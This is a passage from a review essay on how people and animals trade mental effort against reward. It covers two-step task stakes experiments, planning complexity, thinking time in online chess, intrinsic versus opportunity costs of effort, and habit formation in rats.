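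A rough calculation shows why planning earns so little there. Each alien's chance of giving a prize changes slowly and stays between 25 and 75 percent. Suppose the best alien on one planet gives a prize 60 percent of the time, and the best alien on the other gives one 50 percent of the time. Each ship reaches its usual planet on 70 percent of trials and the other planet on the rest. The right ship, which usually goes to the better planet, therefore wins a prize 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 57 percent of the time, and the wrong ship 53 percent. If planning raised a player's share of right choices from 55 to 60 percent, the player would gain, on average, less than half a prize over 200 trials.

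In the redesigned task, the correct ship always reaches the better planet, which may be worth several points more than the other. The planning weight, w, correlated with average reward at 0.55 among 184 people, and it was higher than in the original task. Kool and colleagues caution that this difference alone doesn't show that people weigh costs against benefits. Players could lose points in the new task, and the threat of a loss may make people plan more whether or not planning earns them more points.

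### Five times the points

In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman added stakes to the redesigned task. At the start of each trial, a cue showed players whether their points would count once or five times. Because the stakes changed at random, high-stakes and low-stakes trials had the same background rate of reward, so a player's time was worth the same on both. Raising every reward at once might have a different effect. Another group played the original task, where planning doesn't earn extra points, with the same kind of cue.

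| | Redesigned task | Original task |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 98 | 100 |
| Does planning earn more? | Yes | No |
| Median w at normal stakes | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Median w at five times the stakes | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Size of the effect on w (d) | 0.32 | 0.05 |

The effect size d is the average change in w divided by how much the change varied between people. These figures come from a cautious version of the analysis, in which the stakes could change every parameter of the model, not just w. In the original task, the median rose but the top of the range fell, and the average change was close to zero. The effects in the two experiments also differed significantly (p = 0.014), which is better evidence of a difference than a significant effect in one experiment and none in the other.

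In both experiments, high stakes made people choose the option with the higher estimated value more consistently, and by the same amount (d = 0.40), so the players of the original task had noticed the cue. But high stakes increased planning only in the task where planning earned more.

The cost-benefit theory predicts this pattern. The reliability theories predict no effect in either task, and the modified speed-accuracy rule predicts an effect in both.

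But the two tasks also differ in how hard planning is. In the original, ships sometimes go to the wrong planet and each trial involves another choice after landing, so players may have been unable to plan more. It is also unclear how they could have learned that planning earned nothing extra, since about 180 all-or-nothing trials are too few to reveal a small difference between strategies. Perhaps they guessed, since a ship that misses its planet on 30 percent of trials may not seem worth much thought. This would fit the proposal of Lieder and colleagues, that people judge the value of control from the features of a task, better than the idea that people keep a running average of what each strategy has earned.

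### Who responds to the stakes

In *Incentives Boost Model-Based Control Across a Range of Severity*, Patzelt, Kool and colleagues replicated the increase seen in the redesigned task with 839 people online. The effect is reliable but modest, with a d of 0.35. If the changes in w followed a bell curve, about 64 percent of people would have a higher measured w at high stakes, compared with 50 percent by chance alone.

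Participants received 20 dollars for the session and a performance bonus of only 48 cents to 1.11 dollars, which is around half a cent per trial at most. Yet many players of Gillan and colleagues' coin games kept paying a cent per choice for worthless coins. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but such a small amount can evidently change how people decide when a cue draws attention to it. This makes it less likely that the coin-game players found thinking too much effort, and more likely that they never noticed there was something to gain.

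Patzelt and colleagues tested whether psychiatric symptoms weaken the effect of stakes on planning. People who reported more compulsive behavior and intrusive thoughts planned less at both levels of stakes, but higher stakes increased their planning about as much as anyone else's. Their low w at normal stakes therefore did not reflect a fixed limit on their ability. It could reflect a mistaken estimate of the effort planning takes or the reward it brings, but the researchers say they could not separate this from a weakness in planning itself.

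*Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol* (Bolenz, Profitt and colleagues, 2022) replicated the effect in two groups of young adults, of 126 and 205 people. Payoffs in this version ranged from 0 to 9, so fear of losing points cannot explain the result. In some blocks of the first study, one pair of ships swapped destinations every 6 to 14 trials, so players had to keep revising their model.

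| | Reward at normal stakes | Reward at five times the stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 126 people, fixed destinations | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 126 people, changing destinations | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 205 people, fixed destinations | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The figures are the average reward per trial, before multiplication by the stakes, minus the planets' average reward. Both these earnings and the planning weights rose with the stakes in all three conditions. Players planned less when destinations kept changing, as expected if revising the model takes effort.

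Bolenz and colleagues expected the stakes to affect planning less in people who enjoy thinking, but found no such relationship. They did find large differences between individuals, including some people who hardly adjusted at all. Part of this variation must be noise, because an estimate of w for one person is imprecise, and the difference between two such estimates is even less precise. The noise also makes it harder to find out what distinguishes the people who adjust from those who don't.

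How much people adjust their planning to the stakes seems to depend on age, and young children can apparently plan without yet knowing when it is worthwhile. Smid, Ganesan and colleagues (2023), in *Neurocognitive basis of model-based decision making and its metacontrol in childhood*, describe earlier work in which children between 5 and 11 clearly planned, but did not reliably plan more for larger rewards. In their own study of 69 children aged 6 to 13, 96 percent could report which ship went to which planet. The children who adjusted to the stakes differed from the others in a test of inhibition, the ability to hold back a response, while planning itself was unrelated to any of the mental abilities tested. In other studies they cite, adjustment to the stakes increases from adolescence into adulthood and declines in old age.

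The evidence on alcohol is mixed. *Impaired arbitration between reward-related decision-making strategies in Alcohol Users* used the same fivefold stakes and reports that drinkers were worse than non-drinkers at arbitrating between the two strategies. In Patzelt and colleagues' much larger sample, scores on an alcohol questionnaire did not predict how much people planned or how much their planning changed with the stakes.

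### Does w measure planning?

All of these results depend on w, and some critics of the two-step task doubt that w measures planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan argued in 2015 that a model-free learner can look like a planner if it categorizes its situation cleverly enough. In the redesigned task, a player could treat "ships C and D, with the red planet paying well" and "ships C and D, with the purple planet paying well" as two different situations. With practice, the player would store a high value for ship C in the first and for ship D in the second. After a good payoff from ship A on the red planet, this player would pick ship C next without working out where either ship flies, and would get a high w.

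The objection is serious because there are only four such situations to learn. But it doesn't explain why w rises with the stakes. If the clever lookup took no more effort than an ordinary one, players would have no reason to save it for trials worth five times as much. If keeping track of which planet is giving more reward does take effort, then people are still trying harder when the reward is larger, but they are using that effort to remember rather than to look ahead. The stakes effect is therefore better evidence that people economize on mental effort than that they turn planning on and off.

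Feher da Silva and Hare showed in 2020 that people who always plan, but with a mistaken model of the task, can make choices that look like a mixture of planning and model-free learning. When they gave players of the original task more detailed instructions, most of the apparent model-free influence disappeared. A low w may therefore mean that a person planned with the wrong model.

One reply comes from a brain-imaging study in Ding's doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, which reports both model-based and model-free learning signals in the striatum, deep in the brain, among many people doing the two-step task. This suggests that model-free learning occurs during the task, although the signals may not determine what people choose. Confusion is also less likely in the redesigned task, where ships never miss their planet and players practice the flights beforehand. To produce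 the effect, a misunderstanding would also have to change with the stakes from trial to trial. The criticism is a more serious problem for the control experiment. If many players of the original task had the wrong model of it, they may have ignored the stakes for reasons unrelated to whether planning would earn them more.

In the control experiment, the same large number on the screen did not increase planning. This is the main evidence against the objection that a large number simply prompts people to try harder, without any estimate of what trying will gain. *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*, a preregistered study of 55 people, provides further evidence. The prospect of a reward makes people quick to act and the prospect of punishment makes them hold back, even when the opposite response is correct. Higher stakes slowed people down but did not help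 them overcome these tendencies, so larger rewards evidently don't improve every kind of control. The result is also hard to reconcile with the expected value of control theory, unless extra control would not have helped or would have taken too much effort.

The experimenters also announced the stakes on every trial, so people knew at once when a good choice had become more valuable and only had to use that information. After a change of goal, people usually get no signal that planning has become more valuable. The stakes effect shows that people can adjust their planning within seconds when they have an up-to-date estimate of its value, but not that they keep that estimate up to date without being told. Whether high stakes also help people abandon a devalued action is a separate question.

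### When planning takes more steps

If people weigh reward against effort, they should also plan less when planning gets harder. In *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, Kool and colleagues tested this by adding a step to some trials. A simple trial offered three spaceships, each flying to a different planet. A complex trial began with a choice between two space stations. Each station led to a pair of ships, and these flew to the same three planets. Rewards were equally large on both kinds of trial.

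| Experiment | Players | What was new | w on simple trials | w at the start of complex trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | Two seconds per choice | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 102 | Ten seconds per choice, more training | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 98 | Equal wait for the reward, no extra reward for planning | 0.61 | 0.47 |

In the first experiment, w was back up to 0.71 at the second choice of a complex trial, when the player had only one flight left to consider. So complex trials did not simply confuse people throughout.

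The lower w at the start could mean that people were unable to plan two steps ahead in two seconds. The second experiment therefore gave players ten seconds and much more training. On 12 trials, a diamond worth 200 points appeared on one of the planets, which normally paid at most 9 points. Only one opening choice led to the diamond, and players made it on 92 percent of the simple diamond trials and 88 percent of the complex ones. The 54 players who made no mistakes on these trials were able to plan the longer route, but when only a few points were at stake, they still planned less on complex trials than on simple ones and relied more on stored values.

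This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than it looks. A second analysis, which estimated all the players' parameters together, gave only a 74 percent probability that these 54 people planned less on complex trials. The players whose accuracy fell most on the complex diamond trials also tended to show the largest drop in planning, so ability played some part. A perfect score shows that a player knew the map, but ordinary planning may still have been difficult, because comparing planets whose payoffs keep changing is harder than finding the way to a known diamond.

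People might have planned less on complex trials because the reward had arrived later, or because planning at the first choice had earned less than on simple trials. In the third experiment, Kool and colleagues removed both differences by making every trial equally long and changing the payoffs so that, in simulations, planning earned nothing extra at any stage. People still planned less at the start of complex trials.

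Choosing quickly saved no time in this experiment, because the display stayed on the screen until the time limit. If the only drawback of planning is losing the reward that a player could have earned in the same time, players had no reason to skip it, unless they had another use for the spare time. The result is easier to explain if players dislike the effort of planning itself.

Oddly, though, participants did some planning even when it did not increase their reward. They probably came to the task believing that planning helps, and had too few trials to learn otherwise. They made the opposite mistake from the walker at the beginning, who fails to think when it would help.

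This version of the task would also be a better control for the stakes experiments, because its ships always reach their planets. If its players overestimate how much planning earns them, a fivefold multiplier should make them plan even more.

### Thinking time in chess

The laboratory tasks involve very little planning. Patzelt and colleagues acknowledge the concern that their task is "degenerate", because players make a single choice and always know where it leads. Chess players have to look much further ahead, and chess websites record how long they take over every move. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analyzed 519 million moves from about 12.5 million games on the website Lichess. They left out each side's first seven moves because players often decide on their openings in advance.

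To estimate how much thinking could improve a move, they used the chess program Stockfish. For each position, they found the move it prefers after a search of depth 1, which looks just one move ahead, and the best move according to a search of depth 15. The shallow choice stands for what a player might do without thinking. The benefit of computation is then

Benefit = chance of winning after the deep choice − chance of winning after the shallow choice

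The deep search estimates the chance of winning after the move each search chooses. In one position, the shallow search chooses to capture a pawn with the queen, but the deep search finds that this lets the opponent force checkmate, so thinking is very valuable. In another, both searches choose the same move, so thinking has no benefit.

Players thought for longer when thinking had a larger benefit, in all 11 of the time limits that Russek and colleagues examined. In games with ten minutes per player, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when thinking could raise the chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it could not help. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The link was modestly stronger in better players. The result was the same when a program trained to imitate weaker players replaced Stockfish in supplying the move made without thinking, so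 it was not caused by Stockfish playing more like an expert than a beginner.

With so many games, even a tiny effect would be statistically significant, so the effect's size is more informative than its significance. Within a single game, the correlation between thinking time and benefit was roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Most of the variation in thinking time therefore has other causes, or reflects differences between Stockfish's search and a human's.

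A player can't know the true benefit before thinking, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit from bell curves, as in the speed-accuracy theory. They gave each of the five most promising moves a curve centered on its shallow evaluation, with a width equal to the difference between its shallow and deep evaluations. This measure predicted thinking time better than the true benefit did. Even in positions where the deep search only confirmed the shallow choice, players took longer if the expected benefit was high. Players seem to respond to what thinking might reveal, as they should, although the calculation uses some information from the deep search that they wouldn't have before thinking.

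The cost of thinking is easier to measure in chess than in most tasks, because a player whose clock runs out loses. Russek and colleagues calculated how much a player's chance of winning falls as the clock runs down. They found that the cost rises faster than in proportion to the time spent, and is higher when less time is left. One formula with these properties is

Cost = a × (time spent / time left)^b

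where a is positive and b is greater than 1. The longest a player should be willing to think is then

Longest time = time left × (benefit / a)^(1/b)

With a = 1, b = 2 and 60 seconds left, a benefit of 0.04 justifies up to 12 seconds of thought. A benefit four times as large, 0.16, justifies only up to 24 seconds. If every second were equally valuable, as in the speed-accuracy theory, it would justify four times as long. Real thinking times leveled off in much the way the formula predicts. Other explanations could also account for this, for example that thinking time grows with the logarithm of the number of options, as in Hick's law. But that would not explain why people also think longer in games with more time on the clock.

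Since nobody manipulated the positions, the study cannot show that players decided thinking was worthwhile. When a deep search overturns the obvious move, good moves may also be hard to compare, and comparing them takes time whether or not the player has judged it useful. The goal also stays the same throughout, and a player who uses time well in chess may still fail to notice when a familiar goal has changed.

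The players also used the clock differently from an ideal player. With the same position and the same time left, an ideal player would think equally long whatever the game's time limit, but real players' thinking time varied with the limit. They also moved fastest near the beginning and the end of their time and slowest in between, whereas an ideal player speeds up steadily as the clock runs down. Russek and colleagues suggest that people may store a typical thinking time for each kind of game and reuse it, which would make how long they think partly a habit.

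## Is mental effort costly in itself, or only for what it displaces?

A chess player who thinks for ten seconds has ten seconds less on the clock. In the last of the planning-complexity experiments by Kool and colleagues, the spaceship players lost no time by thinking, yet they still planned less when plans were longer. They may have disliked the effort itself, which would be an intrinsic effort cost that stays the same whatever else a person could be doing. Or planning may have kept them from thinking about something they cared about more, such as what to do that evening. In that case they faced an opportunity cost, even though they lost no points.

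If mental effort has a fixed cost of its own, people should plan more and rely less on habit when all rewards increase. If the cost is instead the value of whatever planning displaces, it rises with those rewards, so people may keep acting habitually on stored values even when rewards are high.

### What people give up to avoid thinking

Psychologists had long assumed that people avoid mental work as they avoid physical work, but Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, found no direct test of this, so they ran one. In their first experiment, 43 people turned over 500 cards, choosing each time between two decks. Every card showed a number, and its color determined whether the participant had to judge it odd or even, or above or below five. The task changed on 10 percent of cards in one deck and 90 percent in the other. Although nobody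 told the participants about this difference, they chose the deck with fewer task changes 68 percent of the time.

The participants were not trying to leave early, because they believed the session would last an hour whatever they did. They might have been avoiding mistakes, which were slightly more common with the harder deck. The researchers argue against this by pointing to 14 people who chose the easier deck 80 percent of the time even though they had a higher error rate with it. But someone who takes only a fifth of their cards from the harder deck sees about 100 cards from that deck and, at the average error rate, makes two or three mistakes on them. With so few mistakes, which deck looks more error-prone is a matter of luck. A later experiment with subtraction problems gives better evidence against this explanation. Its 16 participants preferred problems that didn't require carrying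 a digit, and they chose these 62 percent of the time even before making their first error in a run.

People will even take longer to reach a goal if it saves them effort. In another of the experiments, players won a game by either filling a board with pieces or clearing it, four pieces at a time. The color of the pieces determined which key added them and which removed them, and switching between filling and clearing reversed this rule. In most games, the number of pieces changed suddenly. A player who had been filling the board might find it almost empty, so that clearing it would be faster. After changes like this, players stuck with the slower goal 43 percent of the time, whereas at the start of a game, with no earlier goal to abandon, they chose the slower one 34 percent of the time. However, Kool and colleagues acknowledge that the old links between colors and keys may have biased the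 next response, in which case players stuck with the slower goal out of habit rather than because they decided to save effort.

People reliably prefer easier tasks. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, more than 800 people chose the easier option 65 percent of the time. People with higher IQs avoided the harder option slightly more (a correlation of 0.21), so lack of ability alone doesn't explain the avoidance.

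Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured how much extra money people needed to choose a more demanding task. In their N-back task, a person watches a series of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. After practicing, participants chose between repeating a harder level for $2 and repeating the 1-back for less. The researchers adjusted the smaller amount until the two offers were equally attractive. On average, 25 younger adults needed an extra $1.02 to do the 4-back instead of the 1-back, and 25 older adults needed an extra $1.60. All levels took equally long, and the researchers told participants that their pay depended on keeping up their effort, not on their score. Harder levels were still less attractive after the analysis controlled for accuracy and speed.

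Either an intrinsic cost or an opportunity cost would explain these prices. Someone doing the 1-back can think about dinner at the same time, but the 4-back leaves little attention for other thoughts. The extra dollar could compensate for the unpleasantness of the 4-back or for the lost chance to think about something else.

### Multiplying every reward by five

*An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, by Kurzban and Myers, argues that mental effort is costly because of what it displaces. It rejects the idea that mental work feels hard because it uses up a physical resource. People can do only a few demanding things at once, so working on one task means giving up what they could achieve on another. A passage quoted in *When do we experience effort?* describes the feeling of effort as the conscious measurement of the costs of continuing, especially the opportunity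 cost.

In the A/B example, under the speed-accuracy theory, this cost is 1.2 points (two seconds at 0.6 points per second), more than the 1 point that planning gains. An agent with a fixed effort cost of 1.2 points would also act on its stored values, so its behavior would not show which kind of cost it has.

Now suppose that every reward in the environment becomes five times larger. Planning gains 5 points, so the agent whose fixed cost is still 1.2 starts to plan. The other agent now earns 3 points per second and would give up 6 points during two seconds of planning, so it still relies on its stored values. Under the opportunity-cost view, the size of the multiplier makes no difference, because it scales the gain from planning and the rewards given up equally. A large enough multiplier will make any agent plan under the intrinsic view, as long as planning gains it something.

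If half of the choices have five times the usual stakes, the average reward triples, since (1 + 5) / 2 = 3. The opportunity cost is then 3.6 points on every choice.

| Choice | Gain from planning | Fixed effort cost | Opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choices at normal stakes | 1 | 1.2: habit | 1.2: habit |
| All choices at five times the stakes | 5 | 1.2: planning | 6: habit |
| Mixed stakes, high-stakes choice | 5 | 1.2: planning | 3.6: planning |
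| Mixed stakes, normal choice | 1 | 1.2: habit | 3.6: habit |

Whether mental effort is costly in itself or only for what it displaces, an agent facing a mix of high and low stakes will plan only on the high-stakes choices. The stakes experiments with the two-step task use such a mix, so their results can't settle which cost people have.

With a small change, the design could better distinguish a fixed cost from an opportunity cost. The experimenter has to keep one choice the same and change only how rewarding the other choices are. If planning gains 2 points on a normal choice, an agent with a fixed cost of 1.2 should plan whether or not other choices have higher stakes. An agent with an opportunity cost should plan on that choice when all stakes are normal, because the cost is then only 1.2, and stop when high-stakes choices raise the cost to 3.6.

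Multiplying all the payments in an experiment is a less decisive test than the table implies, because some of what people give up isn't money. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* cites Kool and Botvinick's suggestion that mental effort requires people to forgo leisure. Paying five times as much for correct answers doesn't make rest five times as pleasant. Suppose x points of the original cost of 1.2 are lost reward and the remainder is lost rest. After the increase, the cost is 5x + (1.2 − x), or 1.2 + 4x, which is less than the gain of 5 if x is below 0.95. So if lost rest makes up more than about a fifth of the original cost, even a pure opportunity-cost agent will start planning when payments rise.

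### Changing the average reward

Otto and Daw, in *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, ran three experiments that varied the average reward while keeping the task the same. Each trial began by showing participants the reward for a correct answer, from 1 to 100 cents. This amount drifted at random, creating periods of high and low rewards. Participants had 15 or 20 minutes to complete as many trials as they could, so a slow answer delayed every later reward.

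The researchers calculated a running average of reward per second from each person's earnings. In the best-fitting version, a reward's weight in the average fell fairly slowly, taking about 3.7 minutes to halve.

| Task | People | What made it demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the square with more dots | 32 | The two squares often looked alike |
| Press left or right according to a circle's color | 50 | On a quarter of trials the circle appeared on the wrong side |
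| Judge a box by its color or its pattern | 33 | The rule changed on half the trials |

In all three tasks, people answered faster and made more errors when the average reward was high. A fixed effort cost doesn't predict this, because the work was no harder in high-reward periods. The errors themselves probably didn't create the pattern either, because an error earns nothing and so lowers the running average, which would link errors to low-reward periods.

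The results also pose a problem for the opportunity-cost view. An agent that weighs the current reward against the value of its time should try harder when the reward on offer is larger, but the size of the offer had no significant effect in any of the experiments. Otto and Daw call this potentially puzzling and suggest that the two effects may have worked against each other, or that a number on a screen influences people less than money they have just received. But in the stakes experiments, a cue on the screen did make people plan more.

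People also seem to have traded accuracy for speed in a way that nobody who had worked out the value of their time would accept. In the dots task, the fitted coefficients imply that an increase of one standard deviation in the average reward made answers about 4 milliseconds faster and reduced accuracy from roughly 65 to 61 percent. Participants completed an average of 220 trials in 20 minutes, or one every five and a half seconds. Saving 4 milliseconds per trial would let them complete less than 0.1 percent more trials, while the extra errors would lose them about 5 percent of their winnings.

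Otto and Daw reach a similar conclusion from the task with changing rules. Slower answers were not more accurate there, so people had nothing to gain by trading accuracy for speed, but they still became faster and less accurate in rich periods. Otto and Daw tentatively conclude that a high reward rate makes people withdraw effort by reflex. Such a reflex might work well enough in most situations without calculating what effort would earn in the present one. None of the three tasks involved planning, so it remains an assumption that people would also fall back on cached values when the average reward is high.

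Lin, Ristic and colleagues (2022), in *The Average Reward Rate Modulates Behavioral and Neural Indices of Effortful Control*, extended this work to measures of brain activity. Embrey, Mason and colleagues (2025), in *On-task errors drive effort avoidance more than opportunity costs*, found evidence against the theory using a different kind of test. They gave people a demanding task and varied the value of the alternatives available to them. If effort is the feeling of missing something better, a better alternative should make the same task feel harder. In the first experiment, a better-paid alternative changed neither how people rated the task nor how well they did it. In two further experiments, a more enjoyable alternative may have changed ratings of effort and boredom, but it had no matching effect on speed or accuracy.

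This test is closer to what Kurzban and Myers propose, because it changes the alternative and keeps the task's reward the same. In Otto and Daw's experiments, the alternative was the next trial of the same task. The two sets of results are compatible if people respond to how much they have been earning lately but don't compare the task with the specific alternative. Embrey and colleagues suggest that people avoid demanding tasks largely because they dislike making errors. That can't be the full explanation, because some people preferred easier subtraction problems before they had made any mistakes.

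### When the alternative is inside the head

The opportunity-cost view needs to explain why thinking is tiring even for someone with nothing better to do. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) propose that the brain always has something else to do. Their agent can act on its stored values or pause to replay experiences, using its model to correct those values. Replay doesn't bring immediate reward, but it improves later choices. The agent can't act while it replays, so if it keeps working, it misses what it would have learned from replay. In this theory, fatigue signals that replay has become more valuable than continuing with the task. Pezzulo and colleagues similarly suggested that an agent could correct an old habit while asleep.

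Boredom, according to the same theory, signals the value of exploring the outside world. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a standard formula from computer science for the bonus that an agent should add to an option because it might learn something from it:

Bonus = √(2 × ln(n) / nᵢ)

Here n is the total number of choices the agent has made and nᵢ is how often it has taken option i. Suppose an agent has made 100 choices, 90 for its usual option and 10 for another. The bonuses are 0.32 and 0.96. If it takes the usual option another 100 times, they become 0.24 and 1.03. The other option is now relatively more attractive, although nothing about it has changed. This would explain why people grow bored with a task even when it is still just as rewarding.

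The older explanation for fatigue is that mental work uses up a fuel, usually glucose. Agrawal and colleagues point out that vision has some of the largest glucose demands in the brain, so if this were right, recognizing faces should be more tiring than multi-digit arithmetic. They also cite analyses that cast doubt on the experiments behind the theory. In an experiment they describe by Helton and Russell, people doing a long vigilance task either rested partway through, switched to another task for a while, or carried on without a break. Those who rested did best afterwards, and those who carried on did worst. Among those who switched, people did better when the other task had less in common with the original one. This is hard to explain if all mental work draws on the same fuel, but it fits a theory in which particular processes need a break. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control*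 combines energy costs, opportunity costs and a bottleneck in processing, and adds that the brain's processing units weaken when a person overloads them for too long.

Replay makes the opportunity-cost view harder to refute. The spaceship players who had to wait for the display could have been replaying earlier trials, so their reluctance to plan is no longer clear evidence for an intrinsic cost. But if any unexplained reluctance can be attributed to unobserved replay, the theory is as hard to refute as one that lets theorists choose the cost of thinking after seeing the results. Agrawal and colleagues try to avoid this problem by requiring an opportunity-cost theory to specify the alternatives and how their value changes over time. A good test would vary how much people have left to learn from replay and see whether their fatigue changes accordingly.

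### Effort that people choose

If effort is unpleasant in itself, people should prefer doing nothing. *Do humans prefer cognitive effort over doing nothing* reports 12 studies in which people chose repeatedly between a task that took mental effort, such as simple addition, and one that took none, such as watching a computer do the work. They found little evidence that people avoided the effort, and some hints that they preferred it.

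A defender of intrinsic costs can reply that boredom is also unpleasant, and that in these studies it was at least as bad as the effort. That is reasonable, but it means that a preference for the easier of two decks reflects the difference between two experiences, not the cost of effort alone. A theory based only on replay also has trouble explaining the studies, since an idle person has plenty of opportunity to replay. The value of exploring fits better, because someone who watches a computer do sums learns nothing new.

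Some people may like effort for its own sake. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* matched tasks to each person's skill and found that many participants were indifferent between two similar levels of difficulty, while some preferred the harder one. Kool and colleagues also saw apparent effort-seekers in their first two experiments, but those people may have been choosing an option for its position or appearance. When Kool and colleagues changed both from run to run, none of 37 participants strongly preferred the harder option.

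In 2026, Neuroscience News described a framework in which people avoid wasted effort rather than effort in general. This would explain why people avoided the harder of the two decks, since it earned nothing extra. It doesn't explain the N-back results, where the harder level paid more and people still turned it down until the difference was large enough.

The evidence as a whole favors the view that mental effort is costly both in itself and for what it displaces. People's reluctance to exert effort depends partly on how rewarding their surroundings are, which a fixed cost can't explain, but it persists when effort displaces no identifiable reward. *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* includes both costs in its model, in which people maximize their reward per unit of time after subtracting a cost of effort. In its experiment, larger rewards for correct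 answers made people faster without making them less accurate, while larger penalties for errors made them slower and more accurate. Raising the reward for every correct answer makes each answer more important but also makes time more valuable, so these opposing effects on accuracy may have canceled out.

### What a second is worth

Even if the only cost of thinking is an opportunity cost, the average reward may be the wrong measure of it. Russek and colleagues explain that the average reward measures this cost correctly only for someone who is trying to earn as much as possible per unit of time. Otto and Daw's participants were in this position, since they could start a new trial as soon as they finished the last one. A chess player, by contrast, wants to win the current game. Suppose a player wins 60 percent of games that last ten minutes and 40 percent of games that last five. Rushing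 would bring 4.8 wins an hour instead of 3.6, but the player would lose most games.

A chess player who thinks longer about one move has less time for later moves in the same game, and each second matters more as the clock runs down, whatever the player's average reward. Metareasoning has a more general definition of cost that also covers chess. Russek and colleagues say that a computation is costly to the extent that it leaves fewer resources for future situations.

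The more general definition is harder to apply. An agent can keep a running average of its rewards with little work, but to know what a second will be worth later it has to look ahead, which is what it was trying to avoid. *Performance-gated deliberation* adds that people have alternatives on several levels at once, such as leaving a job and leaving a career, and that the value of each can change with context.

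A running average also takes time to reflect a change. With the memory that Otto and Daw estimated, the opportunity cost in the A/B example would take about a minute to fall from 1.2 points to 1 after all rewards stopped. The stored value of A might fall sooner. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single unrewarded choice reduces it from 10 to 9, which raises the expected gain from planning to 1.25 points. That is more than 1.2, so the agent would start planning at its next choice whether its cost was fixed or based on its average reward. The two views make different predictions if A keeps giving the same reward but the agent's other sources of reward disappear. An agent with a fixed effort cost would never reconsider A, while one that goes by its average reward could start planning about A within minutes, although nothing about A had changed.

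## Reward rate, choice and habit in animals

Experimenters can change the value of a rat's time by changing how often pressing a lever delivers food. According to the speed-accuracy theory, a rat that earns food every 15 seconds loses more by stopping to plan than one that earns food every 90 seconds, so it should rely on habit more. Rats should also rely on habit more after long training.

### How reliable is the effect of long training?

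Adams found in 1982 that long training makes rats' lever pressing insensitive to devaluation, and *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) cites several independent replications. In mice, too, devaluing a food reduced lever pressing for it after short training but not after extended training (*The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity of Distinct Actions to Reward Devaluation*).

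Other animals trained for just as long have stayed goal-directed, meaning they still responded to devaluation. Perez and Dickinson mention rats that stayed goal-directed throughout 20 sessions. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity in an action sequence task*, Garr and Delamater trained rats on a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days and found both groups equally goal-directed on an overall measure of behavior.

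The number of rewards doesn't explain the difference. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, notes that about 360 rewarded presses can create a habit when rats are free to press throughout a session. But in his group's work, rats that could earn food only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses.

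In that experiment, only about half of the tones brought any food. Bouton and his colleagues then compared rats that earned food in every tone with rats that earned it in half of them, keeping the total number of rewards equal. Only the rats that earned food in every tone formed a habit. Bouton proposes that animals pay less attention to their actions once a cue reliably predicts the reward. The speed-accuracy theory can also explain the result, because surprises keep stored values uncertain and so keep planning worthwhile. Neither account explains a further experiment in which the cue was a lever sliding into the cage, and rats formed a habit whether or not the reward was predictable.

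Habit can appear suddenly. *Revealing abrupt transitions from goal-directed to habitual behavior* (2023) describes animals that worked for plain water although they had less palatable water at home. At first they alternated between phases of responding and not responding to the sound that signaled water. After thousands of trials, they abruptly began responding every time, and devaluation no longer affected them. A sudden switch would be expected if an animal stops planning when the benefit falls below the cost. It fits less well with a habit that grows a little stronger with each repetition, unless a small increase in strength can change the choice.

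### Choosing between two levers

Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) ran the two-lever experiment described earlier, in which rats stayed goal-directed after long training. Rats in the choice group could press one lever for grain pellets and another for sugar solution. Control rats had one lever, which earned one of these foods, and received the other food for free at the same rate. Both groups therefore received two foods at similar reward rates, but only the choice group responded to devaluation.

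The groups behaved differently, so the value of time alone cannot explain when rats plan. The speed-accuracy theory can explain the difference because the benefit of planning stays high when two levers are about equally good. However, Perez and Dickinson add that the choice group responded to devaluation even when only one lever was present in the test. With one lever, a rat only has to compare pressing with not pressing, as the control rats did. The theory would then predict habit, unless the choice rats' stored values were less certain because they had divided their training between two levers.

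There still seems to be no direct test of Keramati and colleagues' prediction that rats will form a habit if one of two available outcomes is clearly better. Such a test would compare equal and unequal outcomes under otherwise identical conditions. Two experiments come close, and their results fit the prediction. Turner and Balleine's rats always had two levers, but a signal showed which one would be rewarded, so one was clearly better at any moment, and the rats formed a habit. In 2020, Vandaele, Guillem and Ahmed reported a "habitual preference for the nondrug reward" in a choice involving a drug. But both experiments used prominent cues, which can promote habit by themselves.

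### Food every 15 seconds or every 90

Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, varied the reward rate in three experiments, each with 24 male rats. The rats had two levers but saw only one at a time. In the first two experiments, one lever earned food pellets and the other a vanilla-flavored sugar solution.

The levers delivered food on interval schedules, in which a reward becomes available after an unpredictable wait and the next press collects it. The average wait was 15 seconds for the "rich" group, while for the "lean" group it started at 15 seconds and rose to 90 by the fifth day. The rats trained for 15 days, with three periods on each lever per day. The researchers then paired one food with illness and tested the rats without rewards.

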